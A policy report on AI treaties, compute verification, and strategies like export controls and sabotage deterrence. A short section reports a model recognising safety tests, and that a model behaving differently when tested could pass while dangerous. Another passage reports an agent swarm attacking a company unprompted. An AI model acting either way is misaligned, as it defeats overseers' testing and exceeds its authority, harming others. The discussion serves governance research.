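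The draft treaty bases this last step on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined, and the Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. These enforcement steps would also work mainly against weaker states. Either of the two leading powers could veto a Council finding that it was in breach, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Neither would probably join without that veto. The agreement between them would therefore last only while both feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

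The drafters say that governments are not yet willing to do any of this. They outline a sequence that starts with a joint declaration and hotlines, followed by advance notice of large training runs, and only later by binding limits.

### The appeals of 2026

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Iraq's secret nuclear programme was one such warning shot, and it shows why politicians wait. With no scandal to point to, states had refused for twenty years to give inspectors wider powers.

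In October 2026, a group of scientists wrote a letter on the narrower subject of standards for containment, meaning the measures that keep a system from acting outside the computers its developers assigned to it. Such standards would let development continue, so they would fit Trager's certificates better than a ban would.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue from experience that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, from 2010 to 2018. During his tenure, it oversaw the destruction of just over a third of the world's declared chemical weapons, but Syria used sarin again after joining. Governments can evidently run an intrusive inspection system for decades, but a determined member can still cheat.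 Infectious disease is the more useful of the two comparisons for deciding who has to join.

### Why the least careful capable state matters most

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett classifies global public goods, which are benefits that no state can be shut out of, by how the efforts of different states combine. Sometimes one country's effort is enough, as it would be if a single country deflected an asteroid. For greenhouse gases, only total emissions matter. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home long before the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, but had to keep vaccinating until then. Barrett also describes goods that require only coordination, such as common standards of measurement, and goods that consist of mutual restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons.

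AI safety involves several of these at once. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control advanced systems and published it, every developer could use it, which is the best argument for a joint research project. Reporting incidents in a common format requires coordination. A ban on dangerous systems requires mutual restraint and also has a weakest link. If one uncontrolled system can harm everyone, safety depends on the least careful of the states that could build one, however careful the others are. A careful government can also become the weak link if thieves copy a model from one of its companies.

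An AI ban needs few members at first, but that number grows. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The Montreal Protocol could begin without every state because each new member helped protect the ozone layer. An AI ban that covered all but one of the capable states would delay the danger without reducing it much, unless members used the delay to recruit the last one.

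In a weakest-link problem such as eliminating a disease, the last country usually gains by finishing the job once every other country has done so, and nobody has to force it. Whether AI works this way depends on what the last government believes. Suppose all the others have stopped, and building a superintelligence would bring this government a gain of 10 if it went well and a loss of 100 if it went badly. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from building, so it stops without being threatened. At 5 percent it expects 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so it builds, although the other states would share the loss and not the gain. Even at 10 percent, a government that expects a rival to build anyway has much less reason to hold back, because its restraint would no longer prevent the disaster.

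A shared view of the risk would therefore help keep states in compliance, but a disagreement of a few percentage points over the size of that risk could undo this effect. MIRI's drafters assume that leaders who understood the danger would want to act, and their treaty looks far more workable if that assumption holds.

### Two powers, a few suppliers or everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the leading developers while giving the fewest governments a veto. It would deal only partly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy and run. The two governments could stop their own companies from publishing new ones, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The MIRI draft accepts their continued use and aims only to prevent large amounts of further training. A late entrant could start from the newest published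 model. The two powers would then have to jointly buy off or coerce the newcomer, which would be awkward if it were an ally of one of them.

A club of chip suppliers would instead get its power from controlling hardware. According to the MIRI draft, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A handful of governments, including those of the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could therefore deny a newcomer the means for a large training run. Taiwan would have to take part too, perhaps through a side agreement like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear plants. WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026) reports that the UN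 human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar cooperation, with the states that host AI and those in its supply chains setting clear boundaries together.

As long as frontier training takes thousands of chips, the club could slow late entrants better than a pact between two powers. It could not control chips it had already sold, and would have little control over open-weight models that run on a few machines. Its greatest weakness is China, which has the beginnings of its own chip industry. Beijing would see a club without China as the existing American export restrictions under another name. By contrast, Finke's proposed group, NATO and China, includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

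Under a universal treaty, companies could not lawfully avoid the rules by moving to another country. Hosting a forbidden model would be illegal everywhere, although people could still keep private copies. Such a treaty would also make it easiest to handle countries that enter the industry late, because they would have made their promise before they had an industry to lose. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise gave up a bomb they had never started to build. However, a universal treaty would take longer to bring into force. If it cannot start without a particular state, that state can hold out for concessions, as Russia did over Kyoto, or block it entirely, as has happened with the 1996 nuclear test ban.

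The MIRI draft combines the three approaches. It starts with the two powers, uses the chip supply to draw others in, and aims to include every state eventually. This order makes sense for a danger that spreads outwards from the frontier, but it also means that two governments would write the rules for everyone else, and the other states would want something in return.

### What the others would gain

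Safety is the weakest reason for a state that does not lead in AI to join a treaty. If other states stop a dangerous system, that state is protected whether or not it has joined, and joining may mean giving up a future industry. Scholefield and colleagues consider joint research, shared benefits and trade as additional incentives, and think shared benefits and trade are the most promising. Shared benefits could mean access to advanced models, computing time, or help using the models in hospitals and schools. They might also suit the leading states, whose companies would gain customers.

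Under the MIRI draft, the main reward for membership is access to chips. Members could easily buy them from one another, while outsiders would normally get none and might also lose the right to rent computing power abroad. The draft also describes members' ability to make and own chips without provoking "a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive, though a government outside the agreement could fairly call it a threat.

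The draft gives states outside the Council very little say. The Council may invite them to its discussions, and a review conference meets every three years, but only Council members adopt amendments. In most treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The IAEA's board would be a better model for attracting middle powers, the states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead frontier AI. It reserves only some of its seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Giving more states a vote would slow decisions, so members might let only a few states set thresholds and let everyone vote on the budget and the sharing of benefits.

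Security guarantees could matter to a state that fears a neighbour's military AI. The drafters mention security as a possible benefit, but their text contains no promise to defend anyone. Members would instead agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, even on their own soil. A small state would therefore accept the risk of a strike by a great power that could veto any censure in the Council.

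All these inducements face what political scientists call a commitment problem. Once a state has closed its training programme and its best researchers have moved abroad, the other states have less reason to keep providing what they promised. In 1968 the nuclear-armed states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but after the treaty's other members had given up the bomb, they did much less than those members expected.

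One reply is to make each side's duties depend on the other's. When members of the Montreal Protocol created its fund in 1990, they also wrote into the treaty that poorer states' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. This gave those states a lawful reason to stop cutting CFCs if the rich states stopped paying. It worked partly because China and India could have gone on making them. A country with no prospect of training a frontier model has no comparable threat unless it can withhold something the leading states need, as the Netherlands could with chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips.

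Members could also hand over benefits in a form that is hard to take back, such as chips on the recipient's territory. This conflicts with the purpose of the treaty, because the more firmly a state holds its benefits, the less control the others have if it decides to cheat. Inspectors would want to be able to switch those chips off, and the MIRI draft allows the Council to require an off switch.

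A neutral reserve would avoid some of this conflict. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and a state in good standing can buy from it if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An international body could hold a similar reserve of computing capacity and run approved models for members that a company or government had cut off. The reserve would have to be large, since a modern economy might use AI constantly, and the chips would wear out within a few years. The leading states would have to keep supplying new chips, so the promise of access would still depend on them, but the reserve would give a member some time to find another supplier or leave the agreement.

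## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start by counting chips. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model. Data and code fit on a small storage device, so an inspector has little hope of finding a hidden copy. Compute comes from advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of them and tens of megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could track the electricity instead, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses, so tracking it would intrude on far more people.

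Much of the work on this subject builds on a scheme that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit intended it to let inspectors detect a large forbidden training run without reading the developer's data or monitoring anyone's home computer, even if a government's own hackers tried to conceal the run.

### From the chip register to the training record

The first step is a register like the one in the MIRI draft, in which inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips already in use are harder to register, because inspectors would depend on the owners to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest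 and leave about a million unaccounted for.

Owners would then declare where their chips are and what they use them for. Inspectors would visit a random sample and compare the serial numbers with the register, which would also expose secret resales. A company that did not want foreigners in its data centre could send the sampled servers to a neutral site, after removing the storage drives. Inspectors would also look for physical damage, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections, but seldom without leaving marks. These steps resemble nuclear safeguards. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares those safeguards with AI verification one method at a time.

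Inspectors who find a chip still need to know what its owner has been doing with it. Shavit proposes checking this using the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that change as a neural network learns. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the weights in its memory and compute a hash, a short string that would change if the weights changed. The developer would keep the copy, along with a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. If an inspector later found the hash on a sampled chip, the developer would have to produce a training record that led to those weights.

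A developer could fake its record of a training run, so inspectors would recompute parts of it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they would check random segments. For each segment, they would start from one saved version of the model, apply the recorded data and check whether the result was close to the next saved version. A developer might still be able to forge a record that passes, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for forgeries among the unsolved problems. Owners also use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish such work from training and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

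Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to detect it. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, a forbidden run used 32,000 of them, and each of those 32,000 holds an incriminating hash. A randomly chosen chip has a 96.8 percent chance of not having been used in the run. After inspectors check 71 chips, the chance that they have found none from the run is 0.968⁷¹, or about 10 percent. If the run used only 320 chips, they would have to check about 7,200 to reduce the chance of missing it to the same level.

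Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90 percent probability, within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, and the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock. A stock of 20 million equally fast chips would require more than 450 inspectors, or more than 4,500 if the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP. The method also gives full assurance only against runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, because a chip may not save a hash just after the run crosses the limit.

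### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's plan relies on software inside the chips, which a capable state might learn to disable. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. They divide the inspectors' task into four checks: whether the declared computations took place as described, whether those computations followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. All four checks would need to produce good evidence, because a cheat would exploit the weakest one.

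The first layer is security features in the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and receive only a signed result. Some leading chips already include versions of both, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot project with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues still expect that a determined state could break the current versions. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own comparable technologies and those of its competitor AMD, and manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in a finished chip.

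The second and third layers use separate devices attached to the chips. Network taps record the data that the chips exchange. Sensors measure quantities such as power use, which inspectors compare with what the declared work should have needed. Both governments could examine a simple sensor much more thoroughly than an AI chip, and data centres could add sensors to equipment they already own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is only an outline and would not find undeclared chips.

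The other layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, which means many people could disclose a violation. But a government that meant to cheat would pick a small, loyal team, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering. These methods would probably also reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones, whose staff would take a greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors.

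The next table combines assessments by Baker and colleagues with estimates from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

| Layer | State of development in 2025 | Time, cost or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | on sale in some chips, but probably breakable | several years for new features to spread; replacing 4 million chips would cost about $120 billion |
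| Network taps | designs | perhaps several months of focused work for simple devices; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | partial methods, not a tested system | perhaps several months for the devices; millions of them for precise results |
| Whistleblower programmes | ready to set up | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
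| Interviews | ready to set up | depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | in use | other states cannot easily check the findings |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

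Work on technical tools for checking compliance has barely begun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that metering on chips, cryptographic proof of lawful training and checks that preserve privacy do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for one main family of monitoring devices, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. To check compliance with an agreement in 2027, governments would have to rely mostly on people, satellites and features of chips already on sale.

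### Two training runs, one much easier to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for undeclared data centres would fail first as the permitted amount of compute fell. A worked example shows why. An H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day if it runs at 40 percent of its top speed. A developer who wanted to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × 90) ≈ 32,000 chips.

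The chips would draw about 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the servers and cooling. A run a hundred times smaller needs a hundredth of the chips and power.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | a large cooling plant beside a fairly small building |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | air-cooled chillers, of a kind also found on hospitals and hotels |
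| 10²⁴ | 320 | under 0.5 MW | a few container-sized units with ordinary air conditioning |

Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a computer program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data centre. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection is based on a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

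The larger run would be hard but not impossible to hide. Its 32,000 chips are only about 3 percent of the million chips that may stay unaccounted for, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But many builders, suppliers and electrical engineers would have to know about such a site, and any of them could reveal it. A site with 320 chips could involve very few people.

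A complete register would make even the small run difficult, because 320 chips would be missing from it. A low limit would therefore depend more on the register than on satellites, and it would be weakest in its first years, while old, untracked chips still worked. Hiding a run would become harder as those chips wore out and fell behind newer ones, unless better algorithms made the old chips more useful.

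### The threshold keeps falling

As algorithms improve, the smaller training run can eventually reach the capability that once required the larger one. The MIRI draft's figure of a threefold yearly gain is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

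Suppose governments decide that a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP is just capable enough to be dangerous. The table shows how soon a developer could train an equally capable model in 90 days with fewer H100s than it would need today. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100s.

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain | 10,000 chips would be enough after | 320 chips would be enough after |
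|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 2 years | nearly 8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 13 months | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 8 months | 2.8 years |

Faster chips would shorten these times, since a developer would need fewer of them. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would soon permit the dangerous model unless its members kept lowering the limit, and inspectors would then have to find ever smaller data centres. Past rates of algorithmic progress may not continue under a treaty, however, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, and a limit on large experiments might slow them down.

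Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could withhold a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the newest and most capable systems while governments prepared defences against capabilities that would later become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or the most expensive experiments on algorithms. The MIRI draft goes further and forbids the research itself, which would be harder to check because people can develop ideas without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification could help evaders.

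An agreement can weaken even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it would have far more compute, so it would need 5.7 months, and the leader would have less time to notice the breach and respond.

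A shorter response time calls for closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to one of the countries after about 19 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement would last about 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the countries would never enter it. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, and they leave out the security risk of letting inspectors in. A cap on new chips would slow the process at its source, but it would cost the countries more in lost business than a cap on training alone.

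### What inspectors would learn

An inspector poses a greater risk to an AI developer than a monitor at the gate posed to a missile factory. The weights of a frontier model are the finished product, and a thief who copied them could use the model immediately. Much verification research tries to ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe by reducing what an inspector sees.

Harack and colleagues suggest that rival governments build a neutral data centre together and guard it jointly. When a developer trained a model elsewhere, hardware at that site would issue a cryptographic commitment, a short string that could later be used to prove that the developer had handed over the original data. The developer would send the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where a program that both sides had examined would test it and report little more than whether it complied. The developer's guards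 would control what left the building, and the inspectors would make sure that nobody had tampered with the machines.

This arrangement would reduce the trade-off between openness and security, but each side would still have to trust that the other had not hidden something in a chip or a cable. If a mistake let someone steal a model's weights, nobody could make them secret again. Governments might accept the arrangement first for civilian models and much later, if ever, for those that their intelligence agencies use. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that visitors are less likely to see anything else sensitive.

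Knowing where a data centre is would help an enemy plan an attack. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is less reassuring if an agreement allows members to bomb data centres, as the MIRI draft does.

### Scattered chips and copied models

Companies can divide a training run among several data centres. If a developer spread 32,000 chips over 100 sites, each site would draw less than half a megawatt, and a satellite search would probably miss them all. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will lose little efficiency, and they plan for inspections of small data centres as well as large ones. The developer would need 32,000 unregistered chips and staff at 100 sites, so inspectors could still discover the run through the chip register or a whistleblower.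 If ordinary consumer devices became good enough for frontier training, a register of AI chips would no longer help, and inspectors could rely only on the people involved.

Verification can do very little about models that already exist, since people can copy them without detection and, as Shavit accepts, run them on consumer hardware. Further training of an existing model is almost as hard to police, because a few dozen chips drawing about 45 kilowatts could reach the MIRI draft's limit within three months. That limit might hold in declared data centres, where inspectors could check the records. Elsewhere, governments would have to keep track of very small numbers of chips to enforce it.

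A treaty might also restrict how developers run their models, particularly now that a finished model can perform better by using more compute on each problem. In a declared data centre, inspectors could recompute a random sample of answers to confirm that the declared model had produced them. They would need records of what users had asked, which raises a privacy problem that training records mostly avoid. Small differences between machines can also change the same model's answer. Measurements of power use can help distinguish training from ordinary operation, but they do not show whether users are writing software or planning an attack.

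Large-scale use of a model is easier to detect than small-scale use. A service with millions of users needs thousands of chips, which inspectors could find as they would a large training run. A government that secretly used one dangerous model for a few tasks would need much less hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that such use could fall within the margin of error of the sensors they discuss.

### Tests that a model may recognise

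CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board wants verification to cover whether developers have carried out safety tests properly. Inspectors could use recomputation to confirm that a company had tested the model it was selling and had reported the real score, but not that the model would behave as well after release.

A model may recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous, and a developer who wanted a good result could train a model to behave this way. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for.

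Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. Inspectors could also look at how the developer trained the model, which might reveal an attempt to train it on the answers. Both methods help more against a dishonest developer than against a model whose behaviour its own developer does not understand. For now, an inspector could establish how much compute went into a model far more reliably than whether the model is safe. This favours treaties that set simple compute limits over those that depend on test results, even though compute is a cruder measure of danger.

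### AI agents that obey treaties

Another proposal, from the article *Treaty-Following AI*, is to build compliance into the AI agents that governments use, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents would follow their government's orders unless an order would break a particular treaty. If two governments had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, their agents would refuse to plan such an attack. Each government could then worry less about what the other was ordering its agents to do, and inspectors would not need to read every order.

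Companies already train their models to follow written principles, and the American company Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. A treaty is harder to follow than a company's rules because its parties may disagree about what it means. AI agents could apply the interpretation rules of the Vienna Convention, or the parties could set up a tribunal to settle disputes and give the agents special instructions. The article also recommends that international law treat an agent's actions as those of the government that deployed it, so that a government could not blame the software for a breach.

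The proposal covers agents that governments deploy and leaves private ones for later. It could make a government's promise about its use of AI more believable, but the other parties would first have to confirm that the government was running the agreed agents and had not altered them. This would require the same inspections, chip features and neutral data centre as checking any other rule on running models. The other parties would also have to know that the government had no unrestricted agents elsewhere, and a small number of these could run on too few chips for inspectors to find.

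## Strategies other than a treaty: keeping the lead, deterrence and waiting

Many people who worry about advanced AI think a binding treaty is unachievable for now or unwise. They usually argue that no government will give up a decisive advantage in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same. In a simple game-theory model, whether a government would gain by breaking such a promise depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

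### When racing pays

Suppose two states each choose between racing for much more powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0, unless the project ends in a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and leaves each state with −200. If both race, they split the 100 equally, unless the same catastrophe happens. The table shows a state's expected payoff.

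| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | −200*p* |
| **Race** | 100 − 300*p* | 50 − 250*p* |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only when 100 − 300*p* is more than 50, so *p* must be below one sixth, or about 17 percent. If the rival races, the state does better by racing too unless catastrophe is certain, because by staying out it would face the same danger and give up its share of the prize.

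When *p* is below one sixth, each state races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Only a penalty or a reward can change that. When *p* is above one sixth, a state does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. A state will then hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will too is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ 5*p*.

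| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | no confidence is enough |
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% |

The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and a low estimate by one can lead both to race. If one puts the risk at 25 percent and the other at 10, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, although it expects to lose 12.5 on average.

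The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is probably wrong, since competitors cut corners. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two, a state facing a racer would have an expected payoff of −25 if it joined in and −20 if it stayed out. It would do better to let the rival win, but each state would want to be the one that raced. The payoffs are invented, but outside the example too, governments' beliefs about the risk and their confidence in each other decide whether they face a temptation to cheat or only a problem of trust. Inspectors can largely solve a problem of trust, but enforcement is also needed when governments are tempted to cheat.

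### Keeping a lead and negotiating from it

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of agents belonging to Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

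The essay also called for tighter export controls. It asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a sequel published on 30 November argues that the controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. A company six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first. This approach needs neither China's agreement nor foreign inspectors, which makes it attractive while neither government trusts the other. However, it lets companies slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

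ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and sometimes use smuggled chips or stolen secrets. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not eliminate it.

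Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and equated that with a lead of one to two years. By the same conversion, if the United States gave up half its compute, it would still have five times as much as China, a lead of about 8 to 17 months. Both estimates are rough, and copying has kept the actual gap between models shorter than the compute gap would suggest. But they weaken the claim that any American restraint would give China the lead. President Trump makes a similar claim when he opposes a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

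If the United States has enough of a lead to slow down alone, it has less need for a treaty. It still needs one eventually, because a one-year lead would only postpone when a less careful developer reaches the same capability.

China rejected the plan within two days. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Beijing had made a similar complaint in May 2025, after Washington warned companies about using Chinese-made Huawei chips. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering even with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Beijing has an obvious interest in saying all this, but a government asked to cooperate on safety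 by people who also want to keep it permanently behind has reason to suspect that the safety measures serve to keep it behind.

The American critic Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. A government that imagines a larger prize will accept more risk to win it. In the game, if racing alone were worth 60 instead of 100, racing against a restrained rival would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 4 percent.

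It is also unclear whether China is Amodei's main objection to stopping altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the sequel, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If so, his disagreement with supporters of a treaty is about verification and diplomacy, and better inspection could settle much of it. But no Chinese concession would be enough to win his support if he would still consider a pause undesirable.

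Amodei's essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, as Lorenzo Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. Those talks give limited support to negotiating from a lead. The United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union when it proposed a missile freeze in 1964, and Moscow refused. By the time the two governments agreed in 1972, the Soviet Union had more. Baruch's earlier negotiation, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, also failed to produce an agreement.

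A more limited advantage did help the United States negotiate over missile defence. In 1969 the Senate narrowly allowed work to continue on a missile-defence system that the Soviets feared, and President Nixon's officials argued that they needed it to bargain with. In 1972 both sides agreed to strict limits on such systems. The Americans gained from having a programme they were willing to stop. An AI lead could work the same way only if Washington were prepared to bargain some of it away, but Amodei describes the lead as something to protect.

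In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The controls would then serve as a bargaining chip. They would have to be severe enough to hurt and easy enough to lift, and China would have to believe that complying would get them lifted.

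Controls also make a later agreement harder to verify. A register of chips works best if owners declare what they have, and a company that holds smuggled chips has a strong reason not to. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which foreign suppliers would have no leverage over. Both effects grow the longer the controls last. On 30 November Amodei supported three bills that would tighten the controls and that Congress was negotiating to include in a defence law due by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

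### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that a state that is behind in AI will try to stop the leader. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI. They argue that if a state saw that its rival was about to build a superintelligence, it would have reason to disable the project, because success could leave it defenceless and failure could release a system nobody controlled. It could start with spying and hidden sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each great power can expect this from the others, none should make a bid for dominance.

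They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. They advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear, to build large data centres far from cities and to let rivals see enough to be reassured. Parties to past treaties have often failed to punish proven breaches because they could not agree on a response. This is the weakest part of the treaty record, and the proposal addresses it because a state can act in its own defence without the others' agreement.

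The threat could deter a racer even if sabotage might fail. In the game above, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a lone racer expects 70. If its rival can wreck the project with probability *s*, leaving the racer with nothing, the racer expects 70(1 − *s*). This is less than the 50 from mutual restraint once *s* is more than about 29 percent. The result supports the argument Hendrycks and Adam Khoja made in reply to critics, that deterrence can work with imperfect monitoring.

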